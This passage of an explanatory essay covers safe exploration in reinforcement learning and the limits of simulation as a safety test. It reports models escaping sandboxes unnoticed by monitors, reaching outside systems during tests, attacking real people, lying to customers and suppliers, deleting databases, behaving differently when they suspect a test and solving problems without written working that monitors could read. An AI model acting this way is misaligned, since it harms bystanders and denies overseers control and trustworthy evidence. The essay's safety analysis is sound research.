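which goes to zero. The only way for the agent to avoid E is for such situations to stop arising. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

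If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or what the researchers call incapacitated. They argue that an agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself has lost a great deal of ability. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen can be too dangerous to leave within reach.

### How small risks add up

If each new trial carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving 1,000 trials is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 5,000 trials it is under 1%. If the risk falls as the agent gains experience, the chance of survival is higher and depends on how fast the risk falls.

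| Risk on trial n | Chance of surviving 1,000 trials | A million trials | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% / n | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.1% / n² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The risks in the last row add up to only 0.16%, so a disaster will probably never happen. In the middle row, the sum grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

An agent could lower its total risk by exploring less often, but it would learn less. If it explored with probability 1/t² at step t, it would explore only 1.6 times on average in its whole life. If a better grip became possible after step 1,000, the agent would have about a one in a thousand chance of ever trying it.

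An agent that weighs costs and benefits sensibly may also give up too early. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date will never come. Early in its life the agent has good reason to try B. If it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, however, the probability that B will never pay rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step without reward lowers the value of A from 0.5 to 0.45, so one more attempt at B is worth at most

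(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries B again, even though there is a 1 in 103 chance that it is giving up twice the reward for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he would never be able to settle the question.

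### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment, including the depot where a mangled gripper leads to very high reward. A parcel robot doesn't need such a guarantee. If its designers rule out absurd environments from the start, or its experience with other machines makes them too unlikely to act on, the proof no longer implies that it must try everything. Lattimore and Hutter had also shown that no deterministic program can meet even the weak standard, because an environment could run a copy of the program and reward only the actions it doesn't choose. The theorem is therefore about idealised agents, and none of the robots in the experiments on physical learning is close to being one.

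It also describes only the infinite long run, not when the disaster will happen. If the risk on the nth trial is 0.1%/n, disaster is certain eventually, but the agent's chance of survival falls to 37% only after about 10⁴³⁴ trials.

Cohen and colleagues still think the difficulty is fundamental. Self-driving cars may crash less often as the technology improves, but better technology can't provide both complete learning and complete safety if the agent has to discover the dangers by itself. This more modest conclusion seems right, and it applies to practical agents too. An engineer has to decide which actions the agent may leave untried, or who will protect it while it tries them.

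The theorem also leaves one fairly benign option, which is to make disasters inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A fenced robot cell does much the same for the parcel arm. The difficulty returns when the arm leaves the cell, because it must then use what it learned there to recognise dangers that the cell did not contain.

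### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When it has a lot to learn, it hands control to a mentor, who could be a person or a trusted program, and learns from what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if it watched the mentor for one step, two steps or longer. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. By then it can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy and of its own. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it may get more.

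They tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares. Some squares contained dispensers that gave 1 point 75% of the time. Each square also had a 20% chance of being a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more points than its mentor. It also averaged more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose only about 7% of Mentee's actions.

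The result assumes a mentor who knows every danger, and nobody has that knowledge of a working depot. A human mentor can still help Mentee avoid dangers they don't recognise. An operator may never push a metal rod into a fuse box because it never occurs to them, and Mentee is then unlikely to learn to do it by exploring. But Mentee can still destroy itself between handovers if it wrongly concludes that something new would earn a high reward. Its safer exploration also means it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. If the mentor never tries the switch that speeds up the belt, Mentee may never learn what it does.

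More recent work gives stronger guarantees under narrower assumptions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent apply what it has learned in one state to similar states. They prove that its regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with traps and no resets. If the number of requests equaled the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 times in its first million steps and 10,000 times in its first 100 million.

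An agent without a mentor can still decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that can always abstain and receive a reward of 0, or act and receive at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. Caution can work if some situations resemble ones the agent knows. But Plaut proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out where acting would earn a positive reward.

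### Agents that expect the worst

A pessimistic agent avoids whatever it can't show to be safe. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent pessimistic about its rewards. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal.

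If the agent gives probability p to a future in which every reward is −L, the value it expects is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)·p

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens even if the agent assigns only a 0.2% probability to permanent disaster. Familiar situations seldom trigger a takeover, because the agent has seen them turn out well many times.

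Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when it acts for itself, will not cause any event that a short enough program could recognise unless a mentor has already caused it. The required L doubles with every extra bit of program length, so protection against an event that takes ten more bits to describe needs an L about a thousand times as large. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. Their design simplifies an earlier pessimistic agent, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which had a looser safety bound and no guarantee of how quickly it would catch up with its mentor.

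The agent can't tell good surprises from bad ones. If no mentor has ever thrown a parcel, it may refuse to throw one, even if throwing soft bags would be harmless and twice as fast. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that this could rule out results beyond the mentors' abilities, the results Silver and Sutton most want from experience. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

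No computer could run the agent exactly, and even in theory it takes a long time to become independent of its mentor. It also hands control to the mentor at random, for stretches whose frequency and length follow a schedule in the proof. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor would choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth, which the agent would reach after some 2,100 years at 15 actions a second. A practical version would need a different schedule, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether it can be both safe enough and capable enough for real tasks.

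### Learning under a safety constraint

Engineers can also measure harm separately from reward, as a "cost", and have the agent maximise its reward while keeping the expected total harm below a limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) did this on a real machine in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, using an algorithm called SOOPER.

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good, such as one trained in an imperfect simulator. As the agent gathers experience, it trains several neural networks to predict the result of each action, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it took the action and then returned to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2. An action with an estimate of 2.5 would bring the total to 4.5, so the agent can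 take it. If the estimate were 3.5, the total would exceed the budget, and the cautious policy would take over immediately.

The agent tries riskier actions inside a learned model, where each simulated trial ends when a cautious policy would have taken over in reality. It receives a bonus for visiting places where its predictions are uncertain, which gradually enlarges the region known to be safe.

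Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car's sensors and motors had delays, and the cautious policy came from a simulator that didn't match the car exactly. In five repetitions, the car learned to collect about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, while its measured safety penalty stayed within the set limit throughout training. This is good evidence that a physical machine can improve by trial and error without breaking a stated safety rule.

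The result is also limited. The guarantee holds with high probability and restricts the expected cost of a trial, so it does not rule out every collision. The team already had a safe policy, and the car returned to a starting position after each trial. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that earlier methods without outside help relied on similar conditions, namely a known safe policy, periodic resets and a cost that the agent can observe. Silver and Sutton have in mind an agent that learns from a single continuous life without resets, which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work.

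The fallback policy also has to be good. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained simulated robots with a fallback recovery policy that steps in when a fall seems likely. The recovery policy reduced falls during training but did not eliminate them, and on one four-legged robot it still stepped in occasionally after 16 million steps. On a two-legged robot, recovery policies that were too weak led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training without one.

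### Harm to the agent and harm to others

In the theory, a trap is a state from which the agent can no longer earn much reward. This definition doesn't always match what people care about. If the parcel arm burns out its own motor, the agent is in a trap, but the depot can buy another motor. If the arm breaks a worker's hand and carries on sorting, it loses no reward, so by that measure the injury is neither a trap nor a mistake.

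This second kind of harm has already happened with software. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of other people's work, but could have carried on with its next task.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers both kinds of harm, because E can be any event. An agent that has to try everything will sooner or later injure a bystander, unless injuring bystanders becomes impossible. The remedies vary more in how they protect bystanders. A mentor who cares about other people will steer exploration away from harming them, and the pessimistic agent treats an unprecedented injury like any other unprecedented event. A cost budget protects bystanders only if something measures the harm. The race car could detect a tyre, but a depot's sensors won't record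 that a patient in another city went without medicine.

### Can people correct the agent in time?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, but argue that learning from experience also brings safety benefits. A fixed system can't adapt when its surroundings change, whereas an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change that behaviour. People could also correct the reward. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would have its reward adjusted in response to signs of human concern, long before it used up the earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

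This works well for visible harm that builds up gradually. If the depot's robot gets faster by handling boxes roughly, complaints will rise over several weeks, the manager can correct the reward, and the depot can refund the customers. A fixed robot would go on denting boxes until someone reprogrammed it.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make an error before it can learn to avoid it. If the harm is irreversible, the correction comes too late for the first victim, and some errors are unacceptable even once. An agent that learns from people's distress also has to detect that distress. A patient who receives no medicine may never find out that a robot in a distant depot was responsible, so the patient's distress may never reach the robot. And if the agent's reward depends on signs of distress, the agent could raise its reward as effectively by hiding harm as by preventing it.

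Recent accidents with coding agents show how little time a person can have to intervene. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If a person had stopped it after one minute, more than half the files would already have been gone. The parcel arm, at six seconds per parcel, would have crushed ten boxes in that minute.

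Both agents apologised afterwards, so an agent can evidently register that it has done harm without being able to repair it. These agents were carrying out tasks, not exploring in order to learn, so we can't infer from the accidents how often a learning agent would cause such damage. But they do show that a digital action can cause damage faster than the people responsible for correcting it can respond.

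Digital harm is sometimes easier to undo than physical harm because a backup works as a kind of reset, but it restores only what someone has saved. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent mistook a live database for a test version and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data. A backup also can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

### Is the physical world slow enough to be a brake?

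Silver and Sutton's other reply is that physical experience takes time, which they suggest may naturally limit how quickly AI could improve itself. Even a drug designed by an AI needs real-world trials, and those can't be completed overnight.

An agent can't improve quickly where progress depends on slow physical results. If it must wait months to learn whether a drug works, it can't improve its drugs every hour, and people can examine each round of results before the next begins. But this delay doesn't limit how much damage a single action can do. A robot that learns slowly can still knock over a flask in half a second. Silver and Sutton offer the argument about slow feedback as a reply to concerns about runaway self-improvement, and it shouldn't be applied to accidents.

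The slow pace of the physical world limits self-improvement only where the agent needs physical experience. An agent that improves by writing code or proving theorems gets its results from a computer, often within seconds. More robots can also shorten the wait for physical results, except when the process itself is slow, as with tumour growth.

The depot's second agent, which books vans and writes to customers, meets no such delay. It could cancel 10,000 deliveries before the first customer had read the message. If the engineers want a delay, they have to build one, for example by holding every bulk cancellation for an hour while a person reviews it. This would give people time to stop a mistake while it was still reversible, but it would also slow the agent's learning, so the engineers would have to choose which actions were dangerous enough to hold.

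## How much safety does a simulation give?

If the booking agent worked in a simulated depot, the engineers wouldn't have to hold its cancellations for an hour. If it cancelled 10,000 simulated deliveries by mistake, they could restore the saved state, and no customer would miss a delivery. They could also go back to the moment before the mistake, reword the customer email, and see whether the agent made the same mistake.

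A simulation can also provide far more evidence before release. If an accident never happens in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that the agent causes a serious accident on fewer than one day in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 days without such an accident. One real depot would take 82 years to run that many days, but 1,000 simulated depots running at normal speed would take a month.

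People who call simulation safe may mean that an agent's mistakes there do no harm outside the computer, or that an agent that behaves well there will also behave well in the physical world. The first can be true when the second is false. If a simulated depot leaves out whatever causes accidents in a real one, engineers can learn little about the real depot from thirty thousand simulated days without an accident.

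### How an agent treats weaker agents

Silver's safety argument relies mostly on the second claim. He told WIRED that developing AI inside simulations will help because researchers can see how an agent treats others, including lesser intelligences. He gave few details, but the interest in lesser intelligences makes sense, because people will be the weaker party if his company succeeds. An agent that treats its equals well may do so only because they can retaliate, so it may not treat people the same way.

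*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar proposal, inspired by how people treat animals. The test would examine whether an agent can model others' beliefs and limitations, whether it can manipulate or nurture them, and whether it is morally aware of the inequality between itself and them. An agent could have the first two abilities without the moral awareness, since knowing a weaker agent's limits is as useful for cheating it as for caring for it.

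Helpful behaviour is easy to misread. Suppose a fast robot arm shares a belt with an old, slow one and leaves gaps so that the slow arm can reach some parcels. If the two arms share one reward and the belt is too busy for either to handle alone, the fast arm leaves gaps because that increases its reward. To learn whether it would help without that incentive, the engineers need to test it where helping reduces its reward, for example where it gets 12 points a minute for blocking the slow arm and 10 for leaving gaps.

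But an agent trained only to maximise its own points will tend to block the slow arm, so its behaviour depends heavily on the reward the engineers chose. A simulation is still useful here, because it lets them discover a badly chosen reward before anyone gets hurt. It gives weaker evidence about how the agent would treat people, especially if simple programs play the lesser intelligences.

Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed, which has invested in Silver's company, told WIRED that the approach may produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. An agent trained without human data wouldn't learn deceit from human examples, but it also wouldn't learn what people value, and it couldn't discover those values in a simulated world without people.

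### Cannell's worlds without computers

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell worked out a more detailed plan in his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He wants to build altruistic agents, meaning agents that help others get what they value or increase their power to get it. The agents would first seek power for themselves, which would drive them to learn, and gradually shift to empowering others as they matured.

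To find out which designs produce such agents, Cannell would raise them in a "simbox", a simulated world where they have to cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most advanced would be photorealistic. Magic would replace technology, giving the agents a hard puzzle with practical rewards, and some spells could be as destructive as nuclear weapons. Researchers could watch how an agent used great power and score it on altruism.

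The agents would know nothing about the outside world and wouldn't even have words for "computer" and "simulation". Cannell expects this to limit what they can do, since even a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE could at best have become a Plato. Their ignorance would also protect the test, because an agent that knows researchers are judging it has a reason to behave well. Cannell worries about religion for the same reason, since if the agents believed that an afterlife rewards kindness, the researchers couldn't tell altruism from self-interest. He therefore suggests giving the agents religious beliefs without divine judgment, or with judgment based on rules unrelated to altruism.

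Once the researchers had found a good design, they would use it to train a new agent on knowledge of the real world. Cannell argues that this final training run could be the only extra cost, because developers have to train and compare many agents anyway.

The plan suits Silver's superlearner better than it suits today's language models, which have read about computers, simulations and AI tests. An agent without human data could start out as ignorant as Cannell requires. But Silver wants his agents to discover new science and technology, and one that got far enough might invent the computer and begin to wonder whether its own world is a simulation. If the researchers kept it at a medieval level to prevent this, they would be testing a much less capable agent than the one they meant to release.

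Good results in a simulation would also be stronger evidence about the design than about the agent people end up using, which would grow up with different experiences and might form a different idea of whom to help. Researchers could partly check for this by raising agents of the same design in many different simulated worlds. If some turned out cruel, nobody should trust the design in our world.

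Other events are hard to simulate. If an agent brewed a potion that doubled its intelligence, the researchers would have to give it twice the computing power or a better learning algorithm, but they would already be using the best algorithm they had. Some results would also be ambiguous. An agent that conquered its world might be a tyrant or might be stopping one, so the researchers would have to keep the simulation running to see how it ruled.

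### What keeps harm inside the computer

A simulated depot is a program running on a real server, which uses electricity and may have a network connection. The depot's walls restrict movement only within the simulation, so the agent's confinement depends on what its actions can do to the server.

For the parcel arm, that set can be tiny. Its policy might produce seven numbers that describe a grip, and the simulator can only use them to simulate the grip. If the arm exploits a bug, the result will probably be an impossible throw that scores well, like the simulated creatures that gained free energy from rounding errors. The set is much larger for a language model that writes and runs code, because its environment includes part of the real computer.

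The barriers around such agents have already failed at least once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluation had affected an outside company's systems.

Sometimes a supposed simulation is connected to the real world by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious, so such mistakes seem to be rare. But one of the four cases happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until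 August.

A false belief that nothing is real can make an agent more dangerous than it would be without any simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. This belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

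Developers can add a second barrier by having another AI monitor the agent and raise an alarm. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports on AISI's tests of this barrier in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

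Containing an agent in a simulation depends on ordinary computer security. Engineers can make containment very strong for an agent that only sends numbers to a physics program. An agent that needs real software tools to learn is harder to contain, even if its developers call its environment a simulation.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

Perfect containment does not settle how the agent will behave after release. In earlier examples, a skill failed in the physical world because the simulator modeled friction or the camera image incorrectly. An agent can also keep all its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose.

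Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the monsters but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going to the coin.

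This is goal misgeneralisation. No amount of watching the agent in the original levels could have revealed the problem, because an agent that had learned to pursue the coin would have behaved in much the same way.

In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. The agent came to pursue keys for their own sake, and in mazes with many keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys it could never use.

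Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure in CoinRun much less common. That seems to support randomisation, the method that helps robots cope with an inaccurate simulator. But if the revealing levels are too rare, training may ignore them. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in a fraction α of the levels, and that an agent that always runs to the end misses it there. If each coin is worth 1 point, the agent's average score is

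(1 − α) × 1 + α × 0 = 1 − α

With α = 0.01, it scores 0.99. If training usually ends within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well produce this agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studies a training objective based on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 wherever the coin has moved. If training aims to minimise the largest regret in any level, a level with a moved coin counts in full even if it is one in a million. The researchers proved that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training nearly maximises the average score, but not when it nearly minimises the largest regret.

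They also trained agents in simple grid worlds, including one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Ordinary randomisation produced agents that went to the corner. Methods that search for levels with high regret did better, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

Such a search can find only situations that the simulator can produce. If medicine always comes in white boxes in the simulated depot, the robot may learn to send white boxes to the pharmacy chute without reading the labels. No training objective can correct this until someone thinks to add medicine in a brown box to the simulation, or a real client sends some.

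### A vending machine, simulated and real

Two experiments allow a more direct comparison. Versions of Claude ran a simulated business in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) and a similar real one in an office in *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025). The company Andon Labs was involved in both.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in February 2025 | March and April 2025, for about a month |
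| Model | Several, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most successful | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Customers | A formula | Mostly Anthropic employees, who could message Claude |
| Suppliers | A language model that answered emails | Andon Labs, which posed as a wholesaler |
| Starting money | $500 | About $1,000 |
| Number of runs | Five per model | One |
| Result | $2,218 on average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $476 in its worst run | Under $800 |

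In Vending-Bench, the agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. For each product, a language model estimated a normal price, normal sales and how sharply sales would fall if the price rose. If a drink normally sold ten times a day at $2, a price of $2.20 might reduce sales to 8.5. The program then adjusted sales for the weather, the day of the week, the season and the variety on offer. The simulated customers could choose whether to buy a drink but couldn't negotiate its price.

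The employees in Anthropic's office did argue, and they talked Claude into giving them discount codes and even free products. Claude offered employees 25% off, although they made up almost all of its customers. After one of them asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also charged $3 for a soft drink that people could take for free from a nearby fridge, and it didn't take up an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that cost $15.

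The simulation had no formula for a persuasive customer, so it gave no warning of the discounts. It did give some warning that a model could run a business sensibly and then lose track of what was real. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, decided that the business had failed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. In the office, Claude 3.7 Sonnet described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

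The comparison is suggestive at best. The simulation and the office shop differed in their models, tools, products and starting money. The office shop ran only once, and its loss is not so surprising, since the worst of the five simulated runs also lost money. Anthropic's employees knew that they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed testing it, which most shoppers wouldn't do. The experiments do show fairly clearly which failures the simulation could not produce.

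In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, better tools and a second AI as the manager. The business had mostly stopped losing money, but Claude was still ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such deals. That month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its journalists had persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give everything away, which left it more than $1,000 in debt.

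Andon Labs also made its simulation harder. *Vending-Bench 2*, from November 2025, has suppliers who try to overcharge and customers who demand refunds. The simulator improved partly in the way Javed describes, after experience in the real world had shown what was missing.

The new version then revealed a fault in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers and tried to fix prices with competitors. It also sometimes wrote as though it knew it was in a game. The engineers can't learn from the simulation whether the model would cheat a real customer, since it may have lied only because it thought no one was there.

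### When an agent suspects a test

Researchers call this ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In 96% of the runs in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A simple calculation shows why this weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is harmful, meaning that it would do damage in 60% of the situations in a test if it took them for real. A harmless agent never would. If the agent can't recognise tests and passes five in a row, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is harmful to

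(0.1 × 0.4⁵) / (0.1 × 0.4⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that a harmful agent recognises 96% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. It will do damage in only 0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4% of the tests, so the calculation becomes

(0.1 × 0.976⁵) / (0.1 × 0.976⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 9%

The engineers have learned almost nothing from the five tests. They would need about 190 clean tests to be as confident as before, and more if the agent recognised the same kinds of test every time.

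This is the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has not settled whether this worst case applies to Mythos 5.2. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts of its automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little information about how the choices changed.

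Some recent evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment measured the behaviour of agents. The same statement made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of trials without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

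OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model may therefore fail because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want. If it took the simulated depot for a test of speed, it might ignore a warning light that it would obey in a real depot.

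These findings are compatible because the models and tasks differ. Together they suggest that the size and direction of the error vary from model to model, so engineers can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. Experts can also disagree about how to explain the same results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often voiced awareness of being tested.

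Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model reasoned that everything was simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also concluded that real people were simulated. Failing in a simulation can therefore be good grounds for rejecting an agent, but passing is much weaker evidence of safety if the agent may have recognised the test.

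Cannell's agents would spend their whole lives in a simulation. They would avoid this problem as long as they didn't know about a world outside it, because they couldn't plan to save their bad behaviour until they were outside. Most of today's agents learned about tests from human text, so engineers have to make the tests harder to recognise.

### More realistic tests and gradual release

AISI has built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. It is based on Anthropic's tool Petri, but models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often there than in Petri. OpenAI's "deployment simulation", described in TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026), instead takes a sample of real conversations with earlier models and has an unreleased model answer in them. Because the conversations look natural, the new model is less likely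 to notice the test and behave better than usual.

Both methods should make test results more reliable, but real material is of limited use when an agent takes many steps. The depot's engineers could show a new booking agent last year's emails and see how it answered each one. But if it offered a customer a different delivery slot, the old emails wouldn't contain the customer's reply. Someone would have to write the reply or have a language model invent it, and from then on the test would be an ordinary simulation.

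Simulations also have to become more realistic as models get better at spotting what is artificial. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 came after AISI had built its more realistic environment, although a different test might have given a lower figure. And an agent that can no longer tell tests from reality might take real situations for tests, as Mythos 5 did. Realistic tests are most useful for an agent that behaves the same in tests and in reality. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents interact, is asking for simulations that come with an account of when people should and shouldn't trust their results. For the vending machine, such an account might have included a warning that the customers couldn't bargain.

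Engineers can release the agent in stages however good the simulation is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends that developers rely more on staged release, live monitoring, plans for handling incidents and permissions that they have to renew.

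Suppose the booking agent starts with 100 real deliveries a day and causes no serious harm for 30 days. By the same rule as before, these 3,000 deliveries show that the rate of serious harm is probably below one in 1,000. If the depot then moves straight to 10,000 deliveries a day, the agent could still cause serious harm up to ten times a day. A cautious depot would go to 300 a day first, and then to 1,000. Each stage limits the damage and provides evidence from real deliveries, which no simulation can provide, before the next increase.

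Gradual release works best for mistakes that are frequent, visible and repairable. The discounts in Anthropic's office were discovered within weeks and cost a few hundred dollars. Depot staff would also soon notice a robot that sorted white boxes without reading their labels. Gradual release works less well for harm that takes longer than one stage to appear, or that arises only at full scale, for example when the agent controls so many vans that its choices affect traffic across the city. It also can't rule out that an agent will behave well while it has little power and badly once it has more.

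Live monitoring could catch some of these problems, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems, which lets a monitor read it. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the booking agent's notes may therefore miss a plan the agent never had to write down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

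The depot also has to be able to go back a stage. While the agent handles 100 deliveries a day, the human dispatchers can take over within minutes if something goes wrong. By the time it handles all 10,000, the depot may have let the dispatchers go, in which case switching the agent off would also stop the deliveries.
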